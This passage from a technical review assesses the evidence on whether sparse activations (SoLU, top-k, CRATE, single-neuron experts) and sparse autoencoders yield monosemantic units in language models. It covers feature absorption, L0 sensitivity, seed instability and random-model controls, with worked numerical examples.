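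Small SoLU models have remained useful for research. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, used one with six layers to test a method that turns the text examples that most activate a neuron into a graph of the words and contexts it responds to. They chose SoLU because its neurons were supposed to be easier to interpret, but did not compare it with GeLU. Their tests used only each neuron's top 20 examples and counted a neuron as firing only when its activation exceeded half its maximum, so they did not examine weaker activations, which might represent other features.

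Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) compared SoLU and GeLU in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, but they measured how useful the layers' information was, not what neurons respond to. They used a trained linear layer to join the early layers of one model to the later layers of another. The models had three or four layers and at most 13 million parameters. At every layer they tried, feeding a SoLU model's activations into a GeLU model raised the loss more than the reverse. They infer that SoLU layers may carry less useful information, even though complete SoLU models perform about as well as GeLU models.

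That would fit a design that suppresses some features and recovers them only in part. Another possible explanation is that the later layers of a SoLU model are easier to connect to, since joining two identical SoLU models also worked better than joining two identical GeLU models. Brown and colleagues argue that such differences cannot explain the whole penalty, because both mixed pairs did worse than the GeLU pair. The differences could still explain some of the gap between the mixed pairs.

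OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that training models with different activation functions improved automated interpretability scores, but it does not name the functions. Nobody seems to have repeated the blinded comparison of SoLU and ordinary neurons using examples from the full range of activation, before and after LayerNorm. Small models of both kinds already exist, so this experiment would take fairly few resources.

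## Are neurons interpretable in language models trained with sparse activations?

SoLU shrinks weak activations, but the LayerNorm that follows can enlarge them again. Top-k selection sets them to exactly zero, which no rescaling can undo, so the model has fewer ways to pass along hidden features. Several groups have trained language models with top-k selection or something close to it, and they generally report more interpretable neurons. The improvement varies a lot with the test, and most of the sparse models predict text less well.

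### Top-k selection in the residual stream

Takahashi and colleagues trained models that keep only 64 coordinates of the residual stream per token, using about 20 billion tokens of educational web pages. The models had 8, 16 or 24 layers and a width of 1,024 or 2,048 coordinates. Ordinary models of the same depth and width served as baselines.

In the ordinary 24-layer model, the average token entropy of a coordinate was about 9.3 to 9.5 in the first few layers, dropped sharply around the sixth, and climbed back to 8 or 9 near the output. In the top-k models, it stayed between 6 and 7 in the sparse layers and rose sharply in the last two layers, which are dense. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that individual units specialise more in the top-k models.

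Most of this drop in entropy could occur even if the coordinates did not represent concepts. At a width of 1,024, the average coordinate is active on one token in 16. If it responded to an arbitrary set of words that made up a sixteenth of the text, its entropy would be lower than that of a coordinate active on every token by about log 16 (2.8 with natural logarithms, 4 in base 2). The drop in the experiment was about that large. At a width of 2,048, the average coordinate is active on one token in 32, so the entropy should be lower still, and it was. The comparison has another weakness, because coordinates of an ordinary residual stream can be negative and the entropy formula is undefined for negative values. Takahashi and colleagues do not explain how they handled this.

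Semantic entropy, which is based on how similar a unit's top tokens are to each other, also fell, from 4.3–4.4 to 3.0–3.7. But a unit with few top tokens gets a low score almost regardless of what they mean. Five tokens form only ten pairs, so the entropy cannot be much above log₂ 10, or about 3.3, even if the tokens are unrelated.

The steering examples come closer to testing what a coordinate means. Takahashi and colleagues chose coordinates with low semantic entropy, labelled each one by hand from its top tokens, and added a constant to it at every position while the model continued the words "Once upon a time". Raising a "number" coordinate produced a string of number words with little grammar. A "science" coordinate produced a story about scientists, and a "history" coordinate produced a passage about Greeks and Romans. The "work" coordinate produced repetitive text only loosely about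 work, describing a power plant and a huge engine.

So a single coordinate can push the text towards a topic. However, only one continuation was published for each coordinate, with no comparison to randomly chosen coordinates. Nobody looked for a second effect, so a coordinate that represented both science and something else could have given the same result.

### What it cost

Takahashi and colleagues' results for 24-layer models suggest that top-k selection materially degrades performance, although they write that it does not. The first two rows give perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy, for which lower is better. The other rows give the percentage of correct answers.

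| Test | Dense, width 1,024 | Dense, width 2,048 | Top-k, width 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, held-out training text | 11.76 | 9.33 | 11.63 |
| Perplexity, Wikipedia text | 15.99 | 11.73 | 21.98 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 56.27 | 64.06 | 32.62 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 32.11 | 37.49 | 27.90 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 31.61 | 38.81 | 35.11 |
| WinoGrande (resolving a reference) | 48.93 | 53.20 | 52.33 |
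| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 21.80 | 25.40 | 27.80 |

At equal width, the rise in perplexity from 9.33 to 11.63 equals a 0.22-nat increase in cross-entropy, about five times the increase caused by the L1 penalty in the models of Cetin and colleagues. Accuracy on ARC-Easy halved, to not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The top-k model did about as well as the dense model on WinoGrande and OpenBookQA, but the dense model was barely better than guessing, which gives 50 and 25 per cent on those tests, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

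Doubling the width restores the perplexity on held-out text but not the accuracy on ARC-Easy, as the first and last columns show. The same happened with eight layers. A top-k model with 4,096 coordinates had a perplexity of 10.16, better than the 11.22 of a dense model with 2,048, but it scored 39 per cent on ARC-Easy, compared with 58 for the dense model. Top-k selection may harm something that average perplexity doesn't capture, or there may also be a mistake in the evaluation. In a separate comparison of different values of k, the model with k = 128 has the same six accuracies as the dense baseline to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

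That comparison also suggests that most of the increase in perplexity comes from applying top-k selection to the residual stream at all, rather than from the small value of k. In the eight-layer model with 1,024 coordinates, perplexity was 14.67 without selection, 15.81 with k = 512 and 16.13 with k = 64. Keeping half of the coordinates therefore caused nearly 80 per cent of the increase seen with k = 64. Selection seems to have this effect because every later layer depends on what passes through the residual stream.

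### Top-k selection inside the MLP

Korznikov and colleagues applied top-k selection only to MLP neurons and left the residual stream dense. They trained 35 small language models on short children's stories written by GPT-4, one for each combination of seven MLP widths (from 256 to 16,384 neurons per layer) and five settings for k (8, 16, 32, 64 and no limit). Each model has five layers and a residual stream of 256 numbers. They mostly analyzed the model with 8,192 neurons per layer and k = 8, in which the average neuron is active on about one token in a thousand.

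GPT-4o-mini described each neuron and then used the description to sort 20 new examples, ten that activated the neuron and ten that did not. The neurons' score is the share of examples it sorted correctly, averaged over 100 random neurons.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 0.500 | – |
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
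| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Top-k, k = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

This is the cleanest evidence that activation sparsity makes a language model's neurons easier to describe. Comparisons with the two larger dense models rule out the obvious alternative explanations. Extra width alone helps a little, but the sparse model's neurons are much easier to describe than those of a dense model of the same width, and the gap is even larger against a dense model that predicts text equally well. The intervals are far from overlapping.

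The average score of 0.866 is weaker evidence that each neuron has one concept, because many mixtures of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons could produce it. If a neuron responds equally to two things and the description mentions only one, GPT-4o-mini would recognise five of the ten active examples and could still classify all ten inactive ones correctly, for a score of 0.75. If the description mentioned both, the score could be 1. Active examples are also sampled in proportion to their activation strength, which favours strong activations. The task is probably easier for a neuron that is rarely active, since random text is then unlikely to resemble what activates it.

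Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 random neurons by hand, four per layer, at several levels of activation, and found a specific concept for each. One neuron responds to planning verbs, one to loud noises, and one to the moral at the end of a story. In the published examples, weak activations don't always match the neuron's concept. The neuron for morals is most active on "lesson" in "learned a hard lesson". At about a tenth of its peak, it responds to "that" in "learned that it's important to share", which still fits. Another neuron responds to the colon or dash just before a story reveals something surprising. At a tenth of its peak, two of its four examples are "It was foolish to throw the telephone away" and "Lily didn't like it", neither of which involves a reveal.

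All 35 models share one random seed, so the experiment cannot show how much the scores vary between training runs. The stories are also much simpler than ordinary text. A neuron that responds only to loud noises in children's stories might also respond to other things in a model trained on text about physics or music.

### Trading width for sparsity

The loss of the 35 models approximately follows a simple formula, in which *M* is the number of MLP neurons divided by 256:

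$$L \approx 1.696 \cdot M^{-0.038} \cdot k^{-0.015}$$

Lowering k from 64 to 8 raises the predicted loss by about 3 per cent, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide brings it back down. Korznikov and colleagues infer that moderate increases in width can offset the effect of extreme sparsity on loss. They add that mixture-of-experts models, which divide each MLP into many smaller networks and send each token to only a few, already widen their layers 8 to 64 times without a matching increase in computation.

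The formula is less accurate than this suggests. It predicts a loss of 1.441 for the main model, but the measured loss was 1.466. This error of 0.025 is more than half of the 0.044 that the formula attributes to lowering k from 64 to 8. The factor of 2.3 also compares a sparse model with a sparser one. The dense model with the same loss, which had no limit on active neurons, needed only an eighth as many neurons. Dead neurons also limit how far width can usefully grow. In the widest layers, 15.7 per cent of neurons were dead at k = 16, and more at k = 8, despite regular resampling.

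### Circuits of a dozen neurons

A *circuit* is a small part of a network that accounts for a particular behaviour. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the main model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Korznikov and colleagues found 11 neurons that preserve 95 per cent of that probability when all other MLP neurons are turned off. Some respond to individual words of the prompt, some respond to a character's hunger, and some make verbs such as "eat" more likely. Setting the hunger neuron to a large negative value made "eat" and "ate" much less likely and unrelated verbs more likely.

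They repeated the search for 15 other prompts. With a limit of 50 neurons per circuit, 15 of the 16 circuits kept at least 95 per cent of the original probability, using a median of 12 neurons. Switching off a circuit often didn't destroy the prediction. Three neurons were enough for the model to predict "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", yet without those three it still gave "mirror" 90 per cent of the original probability. Other neurons can evidently produce the same prediction. When circuits had 20 neurons each, removing them cut the probability to a fifth or less in 11 of the 16 cases.

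At most 40 of this model's neurons (eight in each of five layers) are active on any token, so small circuits are less surprising here than they would be in other models. The attention layers also keep working throughout. Korznikov and colleagues did not extract circuits from their dense models, so we cannot tell from the median of 12 how much of the simplicity comes from sparse training.

### Compressing sparse neurons into dense ones

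Korznikov and colleagues also used the main model to test superposition in a new way. Under superposition, compressing the model's sparse MLP into a narrower dense one should produce polysemantic neurons. They trained a dense "student" MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the 8,192 sparse neurons of the middle layer. The student imitated them closely but not perfectly, with a normalised squared error of 0.078.

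For each sparse neuron, the researchers measured every student neuron's average response when the sparse neuron was active. About 20 student neurons accounted for 80 per cent of the response. Conversely, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80 per cent of a student neuron's activity. The strongest influences on one student neuron were four sparse neurons that respond to "own", "they", "together" and "upon", each in its own context.

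Most of the asymmetry between 20 and 150 links follows from the difference in neuron counts, though Korznikov and colleagues treat it as a signature of superposition. If each of the 8,192 sparse neurons links to 20 student neurons, the 1,024 student neurons must have an average of 160 links each. The 20 is more interesting, because the student could have represented each sparse neuron's feature on a single neuron, with eight features per neuron. Instead it spread each feature over about 20 neurons, so its neurons mix far more features than its smaller size requires.

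Sparse neurons that are often active together also had more similar patterns in the student. The distance between their patterns, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), averaged 0.29, compared with 0.44 for neurons that tend not to be active together. Related features often occur together and may share units because they require similar outputs. Avoiding interference alone would lead the student to share units between features that rarely occur together. Even at a distance of 0.44, more than half of the two patterns still overlap, which suggests that some student neurons respond to almost everything. That would inflate the estimate of 150.

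### Sparse only during training

Top-k selection normally stays in the finished model. Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) tested whether applying it only during training is enough in *Self-Ablating Transformers*. They added small gating networks to an eight-layer model trained on children's stories. During training, the model processed each text twice, once normally and once with only the k highest-scoring neurons and attention units in each layer active. The loss was the sum of the two prediction errors. They removed the gates after training, leaving an ordinary transformer with no limit on how many units can be active.

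Their method also avoids the zero gradient that unselected units normally receive. In the backward pass, it divides the scores by the gap between the last selected score and the next one, then replaces the on/off choice with a softmax of the results. With scores of (0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.6) and k = 2, the gap is 0.1 and the softmax gives about (0.84, 0.001, 0.11, 0.04). The fourth unit narrowly misses selection but can still receive a gradient from the input.

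Individual neurons became only slightly more interpretable. Ferrao and colleagues scored every neuron in one of their eight gated models with the usual automated method, and the average score rose from 0.41 to 0.46. Neurons in the model's upper four layers responded to between three and six types of token, compared with seven or eight in the baseline, but the lower four layers showed no reduction. Perplexity rose by 13 to 22 per cent, from 5.73 to between 6.47 and 6.97.

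Ferrao and colleagues subtitled their paper "More Interpretability, Less Sparsity". The claim of less sparsity is based on an L1 norm that rose from 0.44 to between 0.62 and 0.76. They describe it once as a norm of activations and once as a sum over the model's weights. Either way, it measures size rather than the number of zeros, so the result doesn't show that neurons can become more interpretable while activations become less sparse.

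### Solving a sparse problem in every layer

An L1 penalty normally acts only through training. Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, built it into the computation of the model itself. Their architecture, called CRATE, replaces each MLP with two steps of a standard procedure for rebuilding a vector *z* from a few columns of a matrix *D*:

$$A_{t} = \text{ReLU}\big(A_{t-1} - \eta D^\top (D A_{t-1} - z) - \eta\lambda\big), \quad A_0 = 0$$

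The last term is the soft threshold of the L1 penalty. The middle term corrects the activations by comparing the current reconstruction with *z*, so neurons with overlapping directions reduce each other's activations. Suppose two neurons have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and *z* equals the first. With η = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the activations after one step are 0.45 and 0.25. The second neuron activates because its direction overlaps with the first. After two steps the activations are 0.60 and 0.24, so the second has fallen from 56 to 40 per cent of the first. More steps would bring the second activation to zero, but Bai and Ma stop at two to save computation.

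They compared CRATE with GPT-2 models of the same depth, using three versions of the automated score. The scores appear to be correlations multiplied by 100, so a perfect score would be 100. Each cell shows CRATE's score, then GPT-2's.

| Layers | Top and random text | Random text only | Anthropic's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 / 8.8 | 4.8 / 8.9 | 10.1 / 14.2 |
| 3 | 9.1 / 3.6 | 8.4 / 1.4 | 11.2 / 9.2 |
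| 6 | 8.0 / 5.4 | 6.4 / 3.1 | 10.4 / 8.5 |
| 12 | 6.8 / 6.3 | 5.1 / 2.7 | 8.9 / 8.7 |

CRATE scored worse with one layer and better with more, but by 12 layers its advantage had almost disappeared on two of the three scores. All the scores were low. When Bai and Ma trained sparse autoencoders on CRATE's activations, the latents scored 34.8 points higher than CRATE's own neurons on Anthropic's version, but 10.2 points lower on the version with longer passages of top and random text.

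The improvements are also hard to attribute to sparsity. Compared with GPT-2, CRATE uses a different form of attention, has about a third fewer parameters at the larger sizes, and predicts text less well. Bai and Ma argue that poor prediction is not the cause, because CRATE's neurons became more interpretable as its loss fell during training. That seems right, but the differences in attention and parameter count could also explain the improvements.

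### Experts with a single neuron

Making the experts of a mixture-of-experts model smaller and more numerous eventually leads to experts that are single neurons. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, took this step and removed the neurons' nonlinearity as well. A separate gating network picks eight neurons from a very large pool, and each selected neuron contributes

$$g_i \, (w_i^{\text{in}} \cdot z)\, w_i^{\text{out}}$$

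where $g_i$ is its gating score. The layer's full output adds up several such selections. The gating network alone decides when a neuron is active, and the neuron only passes on what it reads from *z*.

This design avoids the usual loss of performance. Schug trained models with up to 4 billion parameters and gave every design the same amount of computation. Models with this design predicted text about as well as the alternatives or better. Adding a nonlinearity to the neurons worsened the predictions, raising perplexity from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1.

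Schug tested interpretability only on a four-layer model for children's stories, and he examined the combinations of neurons that the gates select, not single neurons. The combination for "dog" resembled those for other animals, and the one for the name "Max" resembled those for other names. The combination for "wore" had no close or meaningful neighbours. Swapping the gates for one noun with those for another moved the model's choice of adjective moderately towards the other noun. These results don't show that individual neurons are monosemantic, because a combination can have a clear meaning even if each of its neurons takes part in many unrelated combinations.

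The evidence on larger experts supports the same conclusion but is not decisive. Schug cites a finding by Herbst and colleagues that neurons inside experts become less polysemantic as a model activates fewer of its experts. Korznikov and colleagues, citing other work, write that the active units of such models remain polysemantic. Both can be true, since neurons can become less polysemantic and still respond to more than one concept.

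### Where the evidence stops

The bigger top-k model of Takahashi and colleagues, with about a billion parameters, is the largest of these models in which anyone examined individual units, and the evidence consists of entropies and a few steering examples. The largest model with automated scores for individual neurons is CRATE, at 81 million parameters, where its advantage over GPT-2 was already small on most measures. The strongest result, from the Sparse Transformer, comes from a five-layer model trained only on children's stories. Schug's models with 4 billion parameters and the L1-trained models of Cetin and colleagues, with up to 2 billion, show that very sparse activations are practical at larger sizes, but nobody reports what their individual units respond to. The SoLU ratings cover models with up to 50 billion parameters, but they showed no clear benefit at that size.

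### Two reasons to doubt the approach

One alternative is to make connections sparse instead of activations. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers (2025) do this, and Korznikov and colleagues credit the approach with producing compact circuits that a person can inspect. Limiting connections directly discourages some forms of superposition. In the earlier example with ten contexts and five units, giving each context its own pair of units takes 20 incoming connections, while ten dedicated units would need only ten. But the limit does not rule out shared neurons. A neuron that receives one connection from a unit for Korean text and another from a unit for HTTP requests uses two incoming connections, the same total as two separate neurons with one each. Weight sparsity makes it easier to trace a neuron's inputs and outputs, which is useful even if the neuron has two meanings.

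Small circuits may not require special training at all. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model. The task was to choose the verb that agrees with a subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". About 200 MLP neurons reproduced the model's preference for the correct verb almost completely, and switching them off almost removed it. Circuits made of sparse-autoencoder latents were no smaller.

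Autoencoders did better than neurons in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the MLP's output, which belongs to the residual stream and has no privileged basis. Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the MLP instead, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better estimate of each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap. They found similar results in two of Google's Gemma models.

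This weakens one argument for sparse training, since a dense model can also have small circuits. It is much weaker evidence about whether each neuron represents a single concept, because a neuron that responds to Korean text, citations and HTTP requests could belong to a small, accurate circuit for each of the three. Testing that neuron only on sentences about parents and athletes would never reveal its other uses.

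Arora and colleagues also traced how the model finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons. By hand, they chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons that lead the model to name a capital. Changing the strength of each group altered the model's top answer in the expected way for five of the six. Changing a single neuron from the "name a capital" group could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. So some neurons in an ordinary model have a clear role in a particular task, but the other 234 neurons in the Dallas circuit were not placed in any group.

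## Do sparse autoencoders recover single concepts more reliably?

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a finished model, then look for single concepts in the autoencoder's units, called latents. The model itself does not change, so it keeps its full performance. Bricken and colleagues turned to this approach after they tried to build sparse activations into the model and failed to remove polysemanticity. An autoencoder can have more latents than the layer has neurons, so features that share neurons in superposition could each have their own latent. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents. However, the latents never reproduce the activations exactly, so they explain only part of what the layer does.

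Bricken and colleagues chose a sparse autoencoder over more powerful methods of finding such directions, partly because those methods might recover features that the model itself cannot access. An autoencoder resembles an MLP layer, so if it can recover a feature from the activations, the model's own layers probably can too.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let *x* be an activation vector from the model. The encoder turns it into latent activations $f(x)$, and the decoder turns those into a reconstruction $\hat x$:

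$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one latent's direction, with length 1, and the reconstruction adds up the directions of the active latents in proportion to their activations. In the original version, training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

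The L1 penalty shrinks the activations, and later versions of sparse autoencoders differ mainly in how they avoid this. Suppose three latents would have activations of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.1 without a sparsity constraint.

| Version | Resulting activations |
|---|---|
| L1 penalty, acting as a soft threshold of 0.2 | 0.8, 0.1, 0 |
| Gated or JumpReLU, with a threshold of 0.2 | 1.0, 0.3, 0 |
| Top-k, with k = 1 | 1.0, 0, 0 |

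The gated autoencoder of Rajamanoharan and colleagues computes two numbers for each latent. The first determines whether the latent is active, and the second sets its strength. The L1 penalty applies only to the first, so it no longer pulls down the strength. The on/off step has no useful gradient, so the penalty acts on the first number before it is converted to on or off, and a second reconstruction loss keeps that number informative. The two numbers share their incoming weights apart from scale and bias, so the encoder is equivalent to one with a JumpReLU activation, which returns its input unchanged above a threshold θ and zero otherwise.

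In models with up to 7 billion parameters, gated autoencoders needed about half as many active latents as L1 autoencoders for comparable reconstructions. But the gated latents were not clearly easier to interpret. Raters who mostly did not know which type they were seeing scored 342 latents as 0 (uninterpretable), 1 (maybe) or 2 (interpretable). Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with an interval from 0 to 0.26, and the difference was not statistically significant.

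### The ratings of 2023

The evidence that first made sparse autoencoders popular came from a one-layer model, tiny by current standards. Bricken and colleagues focused on an autoencoder with 4,096 latents, eight per neuron. An annotator rated latents and neurons blind, and his scores reflected how specific an explanation was and how well it fit the unit's activations and its effect on the output. He considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, which means he could not form a hypothesis about a typical neuron.

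A second test separately checked the units' effects on the model's output. Claude read a description of each unit, based only on the text that activates it, and had to pick out the tokens that the unit makes more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is good evidence that latents reflect something about the model, because the autoencoder never sees the output weights during training.

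Neither result shows that each latent represents exactly one concept. Weak activations matched the explanations less well than strong ones, and Bricken and colleagues write that some polysemanticity may go undetected in the weak activations. They also left out 460 latents that were dead or almost never active. Reconstructions from the 4,096 latents preserved 79 per cent of the layer's contribution to lowering the loss, compared with 94.5 per cent for the autoencoder with 131,072 latents. It is hard to say what the remaining loss consists of.

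Even the clean Arabic-script latent failed to activate on five examples of the prefix "al-" ("the"), while another Arabic-script latent activated in exactly those places. Bricken and colleagues regarded this as latents working together. Later researchers found similar gaps in larger models and were more worried by them.

### Splitting into finer concepts

An autoencoder with more latents tends to divide a concept into narrower ones, which is called *feature splitting*. In the one-layer model, an autoencoder with 512 latents had one for base64 text, and the autoencoder with 4,096 had three. One of the three responds mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third responds to base64 strings that encode readable text. In one of the larger autoencoders, more than a hundred latents respond primarily to the word "the", each in a different context.

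Sparsity encourages latents that represent combinations of concepts. If separate latents represent "base64" and "digit", a digit in a base64 string activates both. A single latent for "digit in base64" can replace the two, which lowers L0, and a wide autoencoder has enough latents to represent such combinations.

Bricken and colleagues see splitting as a difference in level of detail, with a small autoencoder summarizing what a larger one describes more finely. Splitting therefore seems compatible with monosemanticity, since a latent for digits in base64 represents one concept at its own level of detail. But we can't infer the number of concepts in a model from the number of latents. The finer latents also don't form a neat tree, because latents can merge as well as split when the autoencoder grows. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different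 Features*, also cite work in which a second autoencoder broke the latents of a first one into more specific parts, so latents are not indivisible.

### How a specific latent absorbs a general one

Feature absorption is related to splitting but more harmful. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" along (1, 0) and the word "short" along (0, 1). Since "short" starts with S, its activation vector is (1, 1), while another word such as "snake" gives (1, 0). An autoencoder with two latents can reconstruct both words perfectly in two ways.

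| Word | One latent for each feature | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "snake" | (1, 0): one active, total 1 | (1, 0): one active, total 1 |
| "short" | (1, 1): two active, total 2 | (0, 1.41): one active, total 1.41 |

With absorption, the second latent has the direction (0.71, 0.71), so an activation of 1.41 reproduces (1, 1) on its own. The first latent has to stay off for "short". Incoming weights of 1 and −1 can do this, giving 1 for "snake" and 0 for "short". Absorption lowers both L0 and the L1 penalty without raising the reconstruction error, so training favours it. Top-k selection also favours absorption, because it frees one of the k places for another latent.

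The first latent now fails to activate on "short", but it still looks like a perfect detector of words that start with S because every word that activates it starts with S. The second latent's direction carries two features, although it looks like a detector of one word.

*A is for Absorption* reports a toy experiment with four features at right angles in 50 dimensions and an autoencoder with four latents. One feature was present on 25 per cent of inputs and the other three on 5 per cent each. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder learned each one perfectly. The researchers then made one of the rarer features occur only alongside the common one. The autoencoder absorbed the common feature into the rarer feature's latent and still recovered the other two perfectly. At these frequencies, absorption lowers average L0 from 0.40 to 0.35.

 

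The same thing happens in real models. The researchers examined Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. In one of them, latent 6510 responds fairly reliably to words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of relevant words it activates on, is 0.81 out of 1. It doesn't activate on "short", but latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, does. Latent 1085's direction contains about a fifth as much of "starts with S" as latent 6510's does, but its activation is about five times as strong, so it contributes a similar amount.

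To check that this affected the model's output, the researchers switched off each latent while the model named the first letter of "short". Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. After they removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. They found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model autoencoders they tested, and changing the width or sparsity did not eliminate it.

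*Matryoshka* training, which Bussmann and colleagues proposed in 2025, is one attempt to remedy absorption. It orders the latents and trains the first few to reconstruct the input by themselves, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full set. Suppose "starts with S" is in the first group and "short" is not. If the general latent stays off for "short", the first group reconstructs (1, 1) as (0, 0), with a squared error of 2. If it activates, the error is 1. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the first group's loss and reduces the L1 penalty by only 0.59λ. The method depends on general features ending up in the early groups, which is likely for common ones but not certain.

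### What happens when L0 is wrong

Absorption can occur even if an autoencoder has enough active latents. Having too few can also cause it to mix features. Jedryszek and Crook cite "Sparse but wrong" (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), which found that latents are highly sensitive to the choice of L0.

A small example shows how the mixing can arise. Two features at right angles each have strength 1. The first occurs alone on 20 per cent of inputs and together with the second on 5 per cent, and the autoencoder may use only one latent per input. If the first latent points exactly along the first feature, the squared error is 1 when both features are present, which adds 0.05 to the average over all inputs. If the latent tilts about 13 degrees towards the second feature, the error on those inputs drops to 0.55. The error when the first feature occurs alone rises only from 0 to 0.05, so mixing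 the two features lowers the average error to 0.038. If the autoencoder could use two latents per input, one along each feature, it would reconstruct every input perfectly, and tilting would not reduce the error.

In the first-letter tests on Gemma Scope, autoencoders with a low L0 tended to have latents that were usually right when they activated but missed many words. Latents in those with a high L0 caught more words but were wrong more often. The best balance was at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 also varied between letters, so the researchers warn against treating any value as optimal. Most concepts have no list of correct answers to tune L0 against.

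No autoencoder in these tests matched a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations with the correct letters as labels. Jedryszek and Crook describe a similar result from a large study by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in which classifiers built on latents did better on some datasets but had no consistent advantage over strong baselines built on raw activations. Losing to a probe shows that a latent's concept often has different boundaries from the one a person had in mind, but it doesn't prove that the latent is polysemantic, because the probe has the advantage of labels.

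### Another seed, other latents

If latents were the model's true features, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents of two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had the same partner latent, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

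Autoencoders with 32,768 latents, trained on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42 per cent of their latents. Those with 131,072 latents, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent. Even across nine autoencoders for the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, while more latents or a larger k reduced it.

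Autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty shared more latents with each other than top-k autoencoders did, even at similar sparsity. This may help explain why earlier studies of smaller L1 autoencoders found more than 90 per cent of latents in common. Top-k autoencoders give better reconstructions, but their latents are less reproducible.

Latents that appeared in many of the nine autoencoders were easier to describe on average, but some that appeared in only one were also easy to describe. One of these responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description correctly classified 86.5 per cent of test passages. The latent matched to it in another autoencoder was unrelated. A latent can therefore represent a single clear concept and still be absent from another training run, so the instability is a stronger objection to calling latents the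 model's own units than to calling them monosemantic. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, one of several possible.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly defend sparse autoencoders in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated the probability that each latent would have a similar counterpart in another training run. Stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. Unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. In a synthetic model, the unstable latents still covered the same few dimensions in every run, but divided them differently. For example, if a model uses every direction in a plane equally, two latents can cover the plane along any pair of axes. The starting weights determine which pair,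 so different runs can recover the same plane with different latents.

Weight regularisation can make latents more reproducible. Jedryszek and Crook's L2 penalty raised the share of surviving latents that appeared in all three of their training runs from below 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. Part of this rise occurred because most latents died under the penalty, but the number of shared latents also seems to have grown. At k = 40, 35 per cent of the survivors is about 600 latents, compared with at most about 330 without the penalty. The gain might be smaller elsewhere, because their unpenalised autoencoders were unusually unstable compared with Paulo and Belrose's.

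They also added a latent's direction to the model's activations while it wrote text, and used a language model to judge whether the text moved towards the concept in the latent's description. Among latents with a valid description, this worked in 13.0 per cent of attempts with the penalty and 6.3 per cent without it. Jedryszek and Crook suspect most of the benefit comes from ending up with a more suitable number of latents, but they did not test this by training a smaller autoencoder without the penalty.

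### Interpretable latents from a random model

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the usual automated scores for autoencoder latents are similar whether the underlying transformer is trained or has random weights. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so a high score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned.

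In 2023, Bricken and colleagues ran a similar control by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their trained model. Many of the resulting latents responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Bricken and colleagues could not interpret others, which responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code. The researchers concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the text alone does.

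The two results are compatible. Even a random model gives different tokens different activation vectors, so an autoencoder can find token detectors in it. These are easy to describe, so an automated score would rate them highly, but a person who wants to know what the model learned would notice that they are trivial. Testing a latent's effect on the output, as Bricken and colleagues did, is a better safeguard than examining its activations alone, because the effect depends on what the rest of the model has learned.

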